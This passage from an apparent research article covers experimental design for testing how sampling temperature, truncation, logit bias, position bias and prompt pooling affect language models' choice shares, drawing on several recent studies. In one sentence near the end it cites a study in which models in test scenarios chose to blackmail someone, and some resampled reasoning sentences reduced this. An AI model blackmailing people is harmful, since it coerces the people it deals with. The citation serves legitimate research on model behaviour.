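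The bias can also cause trouble if an interface adds it at every step of the text, as Cohen and colleagues do with theirs, because it will then favour the token "B" throughout the reasoning. If the model is otherwise equally likely to discuss either option first, a bias of 2 makes it start with B 88% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that such effects matter, because a fixed set of biases, learned from rewarded answers, improved performance on mathematics and reasoning tasks.

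The bias must also apply to every spelling of the label. If B's 30% probability is split equally between two tokens and only one receives the bias, the single chooser's share for A falls to 36% instead of 24%, which could look like a weak mixture.

The last table applies each setting only to the answer. Temperature is 1 and truncation is off unless the row changes them.

| Setting | A's share, single chooser | A's share, mixture with persona already fixed | Main confounds |
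|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.700 | 0.693 | Many different mixtures give the same share |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.967 | 0.700 | Also changes persona weights if it reaches earlier text |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.700 | Hides rare slips and dominated choices |
| Top-p 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.700 | Tokens outside the menu can keep B in the set |
| Top-k 1 | 1.000 | 0.700 | One label may have several tokens |
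| Min-p 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | Can delete a persona with many different openings |
| Final logits doubled | 0.845 | 0.700 | Not equivalent to temperature if a cap follows |
| Activations scaled | No general prediction | No general prediction | Later layers respond non-linearly and can reverse the ranking |
| Bias of 2 towards B | 0.240 | 0.617 | May reach earlier text or miss some spellings |

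## What else can keep choice shares fixed as temperature changes?

Pure random preference predicts that choice shares stay fixed as temperature changes, but fixed shares alone are weak evidence for it. They can also occur when the model's choices don't depend on the options or when the service doesn't apply the temperature setting.

### Models that choose by position

Suppose a model always picks whichever option the prompt lists first. If the experimenter lists A first in half of the runs, A's share is 50% at every temperature. If A comes first in 70% of the runs, its share is 70%. A very high temperature would weaken the habit and move the 70% share towards 50%, but the 50% share would not change.

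Showing each option first equally often keeps a position bias from looking like a preference, but pooling the two orders can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model prefers A by 0.85 logits and gives the first-listed option a bonus of 4 logits. At T = 1, it picks A 99% of the time when A comes first and 4% of the time when A comes second, an average of 52%. The average is 50% at T = 0.25 and 54% at T = 4. Without the position bonus, A's share would fall from 97% at T = 0.25 to 55% at T = 4.

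*PriceBench* shows how common such habits are in small models. It had 28 models choose between New York hotels and showed every set of hotels in two orders. At a temperature of zero, five open-weight models took the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. Only one of them, Qwen3 0.6B, lost the habit at T = 0.7, where its rate fell from about 98% to 52%. Its choices still had little to do with the hotels. A formula based on price, quality and the other attributes had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that is 0 when the formula explains nothing) of 0.031, against 0.114 and 0.280 for two comparison models. A typical hotel's share, pooled over the two orders, would therefore have been close to 50% at both temperatures, even though the model had gone from nearly always taking the first hotel to choosing more or less at random.

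### Matching pennies in twelve presentations

Foster's experiment best shows what pooling can hide. It uses a game called asymmetric matching pennies, in which Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns more when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column earns more when they don't. Row gets k times a base prize for Top with Left, where k is 2, 4 or 8, twice the base prize for Bottom with Right, and the base prize otherwise.

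In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other has no reason to favour either action. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row is indifferent when kq + (1 − q) = q + 2(1 − q), which gives q = 1/k. Column's prizes don't depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time whatever k is.

A second task removes the opponent and the prizes. The model is prompted to choose one named letter with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π, for nine values of π from 1/100 to 99/100.

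Every prompt came in twelve presentations, which combined three pairs of letters, two ways of assigning the letters to the actions and two listing orders. Foster collected 40 replies per presentation from each of three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and 10 from each of three commercial ones. Across the three base prizes, this gave 1,440 replies per role and value of k for each open-weight model. The design included seven temperatures from 0.25 to 2, but only for open-weight models answering immediately. Foster dropped any setting at which fewer than 95% of replies in a first batch were valid. The highest temperature kept was 1.5 for Gemma, 1.25 for Qwen and 1 for Nemotron.

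At k = 2, with reasoning and T = 1, Gemma playing Row chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, Qwen in 1,432 and Nemotron in 1,438. The commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Yet the pooled share of Top was between 49% and 50% for all six models. This was inevitable, although it looks like perfect equilibrium play. At k = 2 the game stays the same if both players' actions swap names, so every presentation with Top listed first produces the same prompt, word for word, as one with Top listed second. Top's share when listed first and its share when listed second must therefore add up to 100%, apart from sampling error, and a temperature sweep of the pooled share would be flat for any model.

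Measuring how often two replies to the same prompt agree can expose this. If a model chose each action half the time on a given prompt, two replies would agree 50% of the time, but Gemma's agreed 100% of the time. Qwen's stated reasoning could easily have misled an experimenter. At a base prize of $100, 98.5% of its replies as Row at k = 2 used the word "arbitrary" or a variant, even though the listing order predicted nearly every choice.

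### A pooled curve that looks like a mixture

At k = 8 the two players' actions are no longer interchangeable, and pooling can produce a flat curve well away from 50%. The table shows Gemma's immediate answers when it plays Column. The third column gives the shares predicted at the other temperatures from a single utility gap, calculated from the pooled share at T = 1.

| Temperature | Share of Left, all presentations pooled | Prediction from one utility gap | Less common action within a prompt, average over all 216 prompt versions |
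|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28.1% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 26.7% | 13.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.75 | 27.5% | 22.7% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 28.5% | 28.5% | 4.5% |
| 1.25 | 29.4% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| 1.5 | 31.7% | 35.1% | 6.9% |

Differences between presentations produced a pooled curve close to what we would expect from a model that draws a preference for Left 28% of the time. Gemma can't be drawing a preference between runs, because these are one-token answers and the odds for each prompt must therefore follow the random-utility formula. At a base prize of $100 and T = 1, it chose Left in 97.5% of replies when Left was labeled Q, in either order, and in 10% or fewer when Left was labeled F. Most prompts had a near-certain answer, and temperatures up to 1.5 rarely changed it.

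Qwen's answers were much less certain, but its pooled curve was still nearly flat. Its share of Left at k = 8 fell from 57.2% to 54.2% between T = 0.25 and T = 1.25. Over the same range, the average share of the less common action within a prompt rose from 9.3% to 31.4%, and the number of prompt versions in which at least 95% of replies chose the same action fell from 122 to 2.

Checking only the listing order can miss a bias towards particular labels. When answering immediately in the game, Nemotron chose the first-listed action 49.9% of the time, which suggests no bias, but it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. The safest check is to draw a separate temperature curve for each presentation. Testing whether the presentations share one choice probability also works. Foster rejected the hypothesis of a shared probability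 for 35 of 36 combinations of model, prize, role and k in the immediate answers at k = 4 and k = 8.

Reasoning removed most of the variation in Row's choices. At k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 prompt versions. As Column, Gemma still varied, choosing Left about 15% of the time, but the presentation mattered little. For Gemma as Column and the commercial models in both roles, the choice share differed significantly between presentations in only 3 of 42 cases, about as many as chance would produce.

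The written arguments did differ, however. Foster read ten of Gemma's Column replies and twenty of Claude Haiku 5.5's. Half of each set chose Left. All fifteen Left replies cited the players' higher joint earnings, while the Right replies mostly cited Right's larger equilibrium weight. This difference is a better candidate for random preference than any of the flat curves, because a model seems to choose for different reasons in different runs of the same prompt. Still, the sample is small, the stated reason may not have caused the choice, and nobody has yet varied the temperature for these replies.

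### Averages over questions and wordings

Pooling different questions has a similar effect. *PriceBench* fitted a logit formula to thousands of choices per model. If the formula captured a model's utilities exactly, its coefficients would be infinite at T = 0, because there would be no noise. Instead, the coefficient on the logarithm of price was −1.59 for Qwen3 4B at T = 0 and −1.42 at T = 0.7. For Gemma3 4B, it grew in size from −1.33 at T = 0 to −2.51 at T = 0.7. The apparent noise at T = 0 probably comes from what the formula omits, such as interactions between attributes. A noise scale fitted across many questions may therefore barely change with temperature. Repeating each question many times separates sampling noise from differences between questions.

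Changing the wording between runs adds another source of variation. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured this variation using consumer complaints about financial companies. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, education, social status and location. A third model, Jev, then gave probabilities for three outcomes (no action, a non-monetary remedy or money). "Persona" here means the complaint's apparent writer, so the results don't measure how much Jev's own persona varies.

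For the probability of a monetary remedy, Priest divided the variation between versions of the same complaint as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Persona effects found in both models' rewrites | 1.6% |
| Systematic differences between the two rewriting models | 47% |
| Effects specific to one rewrite, mostly paraphrasing | 39% |
| Option order and noise when scoring the same text again | 12% |

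The persona share could be somewhat larger, since the 39% may include persona effects that appear in only one model's rewrites. But a direct comparison also suggests that persona matters little. On a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap), two paraphrases were 0.091 apart on average when they used the same persona and 0.092 apart when they used different ones. By comparison, two scorings of the same text were 0.021 apart, and scorings with the options reversed were 0.058 apart.

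An experimenter who gave each run a new wording to sample more personas could therefore mostly be measuring the effect of paraphrasing. Lowering the temperature would not remove this variation. When GPT-4o-mini decided these complaints at a temperature of zero, two style versions of the same complaint still received different monetary decisions 3.8% of the time. To avoid this confusion, Priest recommends writing at least two independent paraphrases for each persona, trying every option order and scoring some texts twice.

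### Certain answers, quotas and random numbers

A share can also stay fixed because the model has a very strong preference. In the task with stated probabilities, Gemma chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 immediate answers to prompts with unequal probabilities, at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. If the gap between the letters was similar across prompts, it was probably at least 11 logits, because there were no exceptions in 3,840 replies at T = 1.5. The named letter's share on each prompt stays at 0% or 100% as temperature changes, which both accounts allow. Its share across all the prompts is 50%, because it is the more likely letter in half of them. Only prompts on which its share is well away from both 0% and 100% can test either account.

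A model that can see its earlier answers may also keep its shares fixed by balancing new choices against old ones. Foster asked for ten decisions in a row under the same stated probabilities and listed the previous choices in the prompt. When told to mix equally, five of the six models moved to shares of 49% to 55%, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent 50–50 draws would produce about 12 such sequences. These runs used T = 1 or the provider's default, but a model that balances its choices this strictly would probably keep the same share at other temperatures. Researchers can detect this balancing by counting switches and avoid it by starting a new conversation for each decision.

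The randomness can also come from outside the model. Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. At k = 2, Gemma used it in 2,829 of 2,880 decisions. Its share of Top as Row was 51%, almost the same as without the tool, but agreement between replies to the same prompt fell from 100% to 50%. In the stated-probability task, Gemma with the tool chose the less likely letter in 663 of 3,840 decisions, compared with the 666 that exact mixing would give.

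As long as the model keeps calling the tool and applying its rule, temperature should have almost no effect on such shares. Deliberate mixing would then produce a flat curve within a single prompt. People sometimes want to randomise too. Foster cites an experiment in which 29% of subjects paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries. Tool logs show when a model is mixing this way, and removing the tool shows what the model does without it. When Gemma had no tool, its reasoning often described an imagined draw, but it never chose the less likely letter when the probabilities were unequal.

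### Lapses

A tremble, or lapse, also keeps a share steady because it ignores the options. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, combined lapses with the logit rule (which they call the Boltzmann rule). For a single decision among n actions, their formula is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × exp(βq(a)) / Σ exp(βq(b)) + ε/n

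where q(a) is the value of action a, β is the precision with which choices follow these values, and ε is the lapse rate. The sum runs over all the actions b. For games with several rounds, they also allowed for short-sighted planning, discounting of future rewards and a tendency to repeat the previous action.

They fitted this model to three open-weight language models playing games about shared resources, in which each move was a whole number of tokens from 0 to 10. The full model predicted new choices better than a version with fitted preferences that assumed near-perfect maximisation. This supports some form of imperfect choice, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the imperfection was due to lapses.

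Abels and colleagues call 1/β the "behavioural temperature" and distinguish it from the temperature used to generate the text, which they held at 0.6. Varying the generation temperature would be a useful test of the behavioural temperature. If sampling the answer causes all the response noise, doubling the generation temperature should halve β and leave ε unchanged.

The fits by Abels and colleagues can't distinguish random utility from random preference, because they assume one set of preference weights for each combination of language model, assigned persona and game. If preferences changed from run to run, the changes would appear in the fit as low precision or lapses. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision-making jointly doesn't guarantee that the two can be uniquely separated. They also found that preferences depended on the task. In one-off allocation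 questions without assigned personas, the models weighted a partner's payoff about as heavily as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. Pooling the two kinds of task would create an apparent mixture of selfish and generous preferences.

Lapses are easier to recognise when there are more options. Suppose a model picks one of eleven actions 70% of the time at every temperature. If lapses cause the other 30%, ε is 0.33 and each of the other ten actions gets 3%. If the model instead has two strong preferences, a single other action gets all of that 30%. When there are only two choices, dominated options, discussed earlier, can help identify lapses.

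Even then, an apparent lapse rate may be a bias. In the stated-probability task, when Nemotron answered immediately, it picked the less likely letter in 36% to 38% of replies at every temperature from 0.25 to 1. A lapse rate of about 75% would give the same result. But at T = 1 it picked the less likely letter in 65% of replies when the instruction named that letter and in 11% when it named the other one, so Nemotron was favouring whichever letter the instruction named. Splitting the data by any prompt feature that should be irrelevant can reveal this kind of bias.

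### Settings that commercial services ignore or reject

A service that silently ignores the temperature setting does more harm than one that returns an error, because an error shows the experimenter that the sweep has failed.

Providers' rules differ and change with each generation of models. On 3 September 2026, Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* stated that both models always have reasoning switched on, and that a request to disable reasoning or to prefill the answer (write the beginning of the model's reply) returns an error. By 26 November, Anthropic's *Migration guides* listed separate instructions for Fable 5.2 and for the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, so these rules need checking again for each model.

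Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, as of 22 October 2026, strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 for all Gemini 3 models. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex reasoning tasks. Some of these models offer "minimal" as the lowest reasoning level, but it doesn't guarantee that reasoning is off.

| Model | Setting | What happens | Source |
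|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Prefilled answer, or reasoning switched off | Error | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Temperature | Not accepted, so the model runs at its default | Foster, November 2026 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet through OpenRouter | Temperature, top-p, top-k | No effect | OpenRouter's guide, undated |
| Gemini 3 and 3.1 | Temperature | Accepted, but Google advises against changing it | Google, October 2026 |
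| OpenAI reasoning models | Temperature | Error if sent directly, ignored if sent through OpenRouter | *Wrong and More Confident*, 2026 |

Foster ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with the temperature set to 1. That doesn't show that other values work, because an interface could accept only the default. Access to token probabilities also varies. Sun and Zhang had it for GPT-4o, but Buchanan and Foster did not have it for their five proprietary models. Without it, an experimenter can't repeat Sun and Zhang's comparison of belief and choice.

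An experimenter can test whether a setting has any effect by sending an extreme value. When Foster raised the temperature for immediate answers, only 85% of Qwen's replies in the game were valid at T = 1.5 and only 90% of Nemotron's at T = 1.25. If a service's replies are as well-formed at T = 2 as at T = 1, it may not be applying the setting, although strict truncation could have the same effect. A less extreme test is to compare the variety of opening words in long replies at T = 0.2 and T = 1, which also works when the service caps high temperatures.

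On a closed model that accepts temperature, an experimenter can still run a temperature sweep over the whole reply. For Gemini 3, though, Google advises against the low temperatures at which the accounts differ most, so a change in the choice share could reflect damaged reasoning. On a model that doesn't accept temperature, an experimenter can repeat the same prompt at the default setting, swap orders and labels, and add dominated options or near-copies. These experiments can reject simple versions of either account, but they can't show what happens when the noise changes.

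The experimenter can also branch a conversation by saving a first exchange in which the model discusses its priorities, then asking the same follow-up question many times from that point. If answers are consistent within each saved conversation but differ between conversations, the first exchange has settled something about the preference. This should work with Claude Fable 5.1 as long as the saved history is unchanged. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, Anthropic rejects a saved block of reasoning if anything before it has changed, so the experimenter can't move the reasoning from one prompt to another.

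Fable 5.1 reasons again before each answer, so even a branched conversation doesn't fix all the text before the answer token. An experimenter needs a model with public weights to hold that text constant and vary only the temperature of the answer.

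## What have temperature experiments on language-model choices found?

Several studies have repeated a choice experiment at different temperatures, but none appears to have fitted both random-utility and random-preference models to the same data. Most varied the temperature only to check whether a result from one setting held at others. The main exception used temperature as its experimental variable.

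### A sensitivity that falls as temperature rises

Jeff Helzner, in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how closely language models' choices follow expected utility. The statistical model is the logit formula, with each option's expected utility multiplied by a sensitivity, α. Utility runs from 0 for the worst possible consequence to 1 for the best. α is 0 for random choice and grows without limit as choices approach perfect maximisation. When α is 20, an option whose expected utility is 0.1 higher than the alternative's has log-odds of 2 and is chosen 88% of the time. Helzner keeps α separate from the sampling temperature T and asks how one changes with the other.

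The experiment tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same two tasks. In one, the models picked the insurance claim that most needed investigation. In the other, they picked among gambles on urns, some of which had partly unknown contents, and the gambles paid $0 to $3. Each task had 30 items, and each menu showed two to four of them. Helzner collected 300 choices at each of five temperatures, using about 100 menus in three orders. The temperatures ran from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude, whose interface allows no higher setting.

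| Model and task | Change in α per unit of T | 90% interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's choices followed expected utility less closely at higher temperatures in both tasks, as random utility predicts. If all the noise comes from sampling the answer, random utility also predicts that α is inversely proportional to T. The next table compares this prediction with GPT-4o's results on the urns. Its last column assumes that the fitted formula also gets the utilities wrong, by an amount that doesn't depend on temperature. We add the variance of this fixed error to the variance of the sampling noise, and choose the sizes of the error and the noise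 to match the estimates at T = 0 and T = 1.

| Temperature | Estimated α | 90% interval | Sampling noise only, matched at T = 1 | Fixed error plus sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.4 | 74.4 to 167.2 | No limit | 110 |
| 0.3 | 106.9 | 72.6 to 163.8 | 280 | 107 |
| 0.7 | 99.5 | 65.4 to 154.6 | 120 | 95 |
| 1 | 84.0 | 57.1 to 126.1 | 84 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 52.2 | 35.5 to 80.3 | 56 | 68 |

Sampling noise alone fits the choices well at T = 0.7 and above, but badly at lower temperatures. Helzner's starting assumptions explain some of the poor fit, because they gave 90% probability to values of α between about 10 and 124, but probably not all of it, since the data narrowed the uncertainty about α to about a third of its original width.

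The levelling off of the curve at low temperatures doesn't favour either account. It might suggest a mixture of preferences, but a single fixed preference fits the last column about as well as could be expected, because one formula has to describe 30 different gambles and its errors remain when the sampling noise is gone.

### Why Claude's flat result is inconclusive

Claude's sensitivity hardly changed with temperature in the insurance task, with estimates of 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55 as T rose from 0 to 1. Pure random preference predicts no change, so one might conclude that GPT-4o has noisy utilities and Claude has shifting preferences.

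Helzner shows why this would be a mistake by calculating the smallest slope that the insurance experiment could reliably have detected in Claude. We can be 95% sure that α falls only if the upper end of the 90% interval is below zero. The interval extends about 37 on either side of its midpoint, so the slope would have to be about −36 or steeper, enough to halve α between T = 0 and T = 1. The experiment would not have detected a slope like GPT-4o's −25. Helzner puts the probability that GPT-4o's slope is steeper than Claude's at only 0.82.

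The Claude data count against the simplest version of random utility, though. If sampling the answer caused all the noise, α would be five times as high at T = 0.2 as at T = 1, but the estimates were 53 and 55. As with GPT-4o, a fixed error in the formula could explain this, particularly if Claude's logit gaps are so large that sampling rarely changes its answer.

### Temperature also changed the assessments

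The models in Helzner's experiment first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose among the assessments. A separate program converted each assessment into 32 numbers, from which the fitted formula estimated expected utilities. The models wrote new assessments at every temperature, so T affected both the assessments and the choice among them. Vaguer assessments at T = 1.5 could lower α even if the models had still chosen at T = 1. Helzner says that the results can't separate these effects, and suggests holding the assessments fixed while the temperature changes.

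The design also creates a problem for random preference. All 300 choices at a given temperature used the same 30 assessments. If the assessments determined what the model preferred, it drew those preferences once per temperature, not once per choice. Variation between draws would then appear as irregular differences between temperatures. Claude's estimates roughly fit this pattern, but they are also consistent with ordinary estimation error.

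Helzner also warns that a low α could equally come from a model that maximises something else, or whose preferences vary within a session, as from noisy maximisation. Suppose a model makes no errors but draws a preference for A 70% of the time, on a menu where the formula puts A ahead by 0.1. The fitted α will be about 8.5, the same as for a model with a single preference and a lot of noise.

### A majority effect that ignores temperature

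*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a more surprising stability. The paper studies how opinions spread in groups of language models by measuring how the probability that a model adopts an opinion depends on how many others hold it. The fitted curve is a hyperbolic tangent, which has the same S-shape as the logit formula. Its parameter β represents the pull of the majority, and h represents the model's own leaning.

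For Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, the curves at T = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 nearly coincide on three pairs of opinions. The parameters β and h, which together determine the curve's steepness and position, vary by less than their estimation error. The paper presents this as evidence that its results don't depend on temperature, but temperature should change the steepness. If the only noise came from sampling a one-token answer to a fixed prompt, both parameters would be five times as large at T = 0.1 as at T = 0.5.

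Some other source of variation must therefore determine the steepness. The model could be settling on a preference in the text it writes before the answer. If that preference varies between responses, the choices come from a mixture, which has a plateau at low temperatures. Prompts that show the same majority could also differ in which answer they produce, with each prompt's answer nearly certain. Foster's matching-pennies experiment and *PriceBench* both showed that pooling prompts can hide the effect of temperature in this way.

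### Fitted utilities that correlate above 0.99

Other studies checked whether a model's ranking of options changes with temperature. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated models' utilities for 500 briefly described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times at T = 1, with the outcomes in both orders.

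One study fitted Thurstone's version of random utility, estimating an average utility and a spread for each outcome. It repeated the fit at other temperatures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the average utilities correlated above 0.99. Changing the number of repeats per question mattered more, at least for GPT-4o.

This correlation couldn't have shown much, because a correlation ignores scale. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 at T = 1. Halving the temperature doubles every log-odds, so the utilities become 0, 2 and 4 if the spread stays fixed, and the two sets correlate perfectly. The spreads would have been more informative, but the comparison covers only the averages. With single-token answers, no temperature test could have separated the random-utility and random-preference accounts.

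Averaging over the two orders can also make a completely predictable answer look like an even split. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and scoring such pairs as 50–50 improved their predictions. That scoring is reasonable for estimating utilities but misleading in a temperature test.

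### Country rankings across six temperatures

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, questioned whether a model has a single set of utilities. They asked five models to compare 15 countries on six traits, including "better vibes" and life expectancy. The models made these comparisons either when answering a plain question or when writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

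For Llama 3.3 70B, they repeated the experiment at T = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and compared each with T = 1. From T = 0.2 to 0.8, the rankings had an average rank correlation of at least 0.992 with those at T = 1, and countries moved by about a fifth of a place on average. At T = 0, the correlation was 0.976 and the average move was 0.54 places. The underlying choices differed significantly in 8 of 150 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance at the 5% level. Changing what the model was writing made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons.

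This is good evidence that context affects these rankings more than temperature does. It only weakly supports the conclusion that temperature did not change the choices, because the test was poor at detecting a change in noise. The test combines the shifts on all 105 pairs of countries and works best when they go in the same direction. Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to choose whichever country it already favors. This raises the first country's odds in some pairs and lowers them in others, so the shifts largely cancel out.

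Trhlik and colleagues also excluded the roughly one-fifth of decisions in which the model's choice changed when they reversed the order of the countries. Suppose a model picks A 70% of the time in either order, and the two choices are independent. It picks A both times in 49% of cases and B both times in 9%, so A's share of the remaining decisions is 84.5%. Halving the temperature would have raised A's share by the same amount. The exclusion removes much of the noise that a temperature experiment needs to measure.

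A separate comparison gives more evidence about where the variation comes from. When Llama had to answer without reasoning, its choices agreed across the two orders 87.7% of the time, up from 81.6% with reasoning. The number of significant differences between contexts rose from 22 to 41 out of 60. Reasoning may have added variation, as it would if it led to different preferences in different runs. But the instructions also changed, and agreement between orders depends on position bias as well as randomness. In other tasks, Foster found that reasoning made choices more deterministic.

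### What models would pay for a hotel room

Manon Reusens and colleagues, in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had three models make 240 choices between hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. They fitted a logit formula and divided the coefficient on each feature by the coefficient on price to estimate how much a model would pay for that feature. The main results use a temperature of 0. As a check, they ran each model ten more times at a temperature of 0.7, with the rooms in both orders.

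The estimates from all ten runs together were close to those at T = 0. Estimates from individual runs varied most for Llama 3.3 70B and least for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may be partly because the estimates are divided by the price coefficient, and an error in that coefficient has a larger effect when the coefficient is close to zero. At T = 0, after rescaling the features to a common unit, it was −1.17 for Llama and −13.25 for Gemini.

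Reversing the order of the rooms could change the estimated values greatly, even at a fixed temperature. At T = 0, Llama's estimated value for a harbour view was HK$511 in one order and HK$193 in the other. GPT-4o's estimated values were HK$116 and HK$365.

Like Buchanan and Foster's β, willingness to pay is a ratio of coefficients, so random utility predicts that estimates of it will stay stable as temperature changes. A mixture of preferences predicts the same if those preferences weigh the features similarly. The coefficients themselves would have been more useful, but they also need careful interpretation. At T = 0 there is almost no sampling noise, yet the formula for Llama had a pseudo-R² of only 0.63. Reusens and colleagues acknowledge that the random term at T = 0 reflects unexplained differences between the 240 choices, rather than randomness when the model repeats a choice. Temperature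 doesn't directly control those differences.

### Stable rankings fit both accounts

If a model's ranking of the options stays the same when the temperature changes, that is evidence that the ranking is robust. It doesn't show why the model's answers vary, because random-utility and random-preference accounts both usually predict a stable ranking. In the random-utility account, temperature divides every utility gap by the same number, which preserves the order of the options, while in the random-preference account, temperature has no effect on choice shares.

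The table shows the effect of raising the answer-stage temperature from 0.25 to 1. For the question in the last row, A's share is about 70% at T = 1. The mixture is the earlier one, in which the two personas have gaps of 4 logits.

| Quantity | One fixed utility | Preference fixed before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of options | Unchanged | Usually unchanged |
| Correlation between fitted utilities | 1 | Usually close to 1 |
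| Ratio of two coefficients | Unchanged | Unchanged if all the preferences weigh the features alike |
| Log-odds of A over B | Falls from 3.39 to 0.85 | Falls from 0.85 to 0.81 |

Only the last row clearly separates the accounts, and it is the one that a ranking or a correlation discards.

A mixture can sometimes reverse a majority as the temperature changes, which one fixed utility cannot do. But summaries of the whole ranking are poor at detecting reversals. If four separate pairs of neighbours swap places in a list of 15 countries, the rank correlation is still 0.986 and the average country moves by 0.53 places. Trhlik and colleagues saw an average move of about that size at T = 0. That movement could include real reversals, but it could also be chance, because they ran each comparison only once at that temperature. Their rankings count each country's wins against 14 opponents, so the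 majority for one pair could also reverse without changing the ranking.

In their second experiment, they measured models' utilities for 50 outcomes in the same five contexts. The rank correlation between contexts averaged 0.96. Despite this high correlation, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which the model would trade one for the other was about 2.5 times as high in one context as in another.

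### The missing measurement

None of these studies reports the most useful number, which would have been the log-odds for each question at each temperature, calculated separately for each text that came before the answer.

Even without separating the texts, log-odds for each question would have shown how much temperature affected the choices. Trhlik and colleagues collected about 40 answers per pair of countries in each context, counting both orders. If a pair is split 28 to 12 at T = 1, random utility predicts a split of about 39 to 1 at T = 0.2. If the split instead stayed near 28 to 12, that would suggest a source of variation that lowering the temperature doesn't remove, such as a position bias or an unusually balanced mixture.

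A change in the odds to 39 to 1 would be harder to interpret, because the temperature also applied to the reasoning, and a mixture could then produce nearly the same change. Grouping the answers by the reasoning text that preceded them would help. If the odds for a given text became more extreme as the temperature of the answer stage fell, the reasoning had not fully determined the choice. If each text already led almost always to one country, the reasoning had determined the choice, and the variation came from differences between texts.

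Trhlik and colleagues have released more than 1.2 million decisions along with the models' reasoning, but with only one answer per text. Calculating these odds requires either the token probabilities or many answers generated from the same saved text. Foster's prompt-by-prompt results at different temperatures cover only immediate answers, and in Sun and Zhang's nappy experiment the text before the choice was usually just a few words long.

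## What would a clean test look like?

A clean test changes the temperature of the answer while keeping the text before it the same, then changes that text while keeping the answer's temperature the same. The experimenter needs to run a model with public weights locally.

### Saving the text before the answer

The experimenter first asks the model to think about a choice without making it. The prompt might describe €30 for certain and an 80% chance of €45, without lettering the options, and ask what matters in deciding between them. The model writes a few paragraphs at a fixed temperature, say T = 1, with top-p off so that rare openings can still occur. The experimenter saves the whole exchange as a prefix and repeats this a hundred times or more.

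In a second message, the experimenter lists the options as A and B and asks for one letter, with further reasoning switched off. The experimenter sends versions of this message to several copies of each prefix, so that each option appears in both positions and under both letters.

In a clean test, the model has to write the prefix itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into models' reasoning in scenarios where the model could blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences the model itself produced when resampled at that point changed the rate much more, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

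By default, vLLM, a standard inference library, returns log-probabilities calculated before it applies temperature, penalties and truncation. It can return them for a chosen list of tokens, such as every spelling of the two labels. If the experimenter also samples answers, top-p, top-k and min-p should be off, and so should repetition penalties, which lower the score of any label already in the text.

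Once we have the logits, we can calculate the effect of the answer temperature. If g(i) is the gap between the two options after prefix i, the share for A at answer temperature T is the average of S(g(i)/T) over all the saved prefixes. Drawing answers at several temperatures only checks that the software works. The evidence for one account or the other comes from how the gaps differ between prefixes, and from what happens to them when the prefix temperature changes. (On software that hides the logits, a logit bias can measure the same gaps.)

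### Changing one temperature at a time

The table uses the earlier examples of the single chooser with a gap of 0.85 logits and the 70–30 mixture of personas with gaps of 4 logits. We assume that the first token of the prefix reveals the persona.

| Prefix temperature | Answer temperature | A's share, single chooser | A's share, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.700 |
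| 1 | 2 | 0.604 | 0.652 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.601 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.845 |

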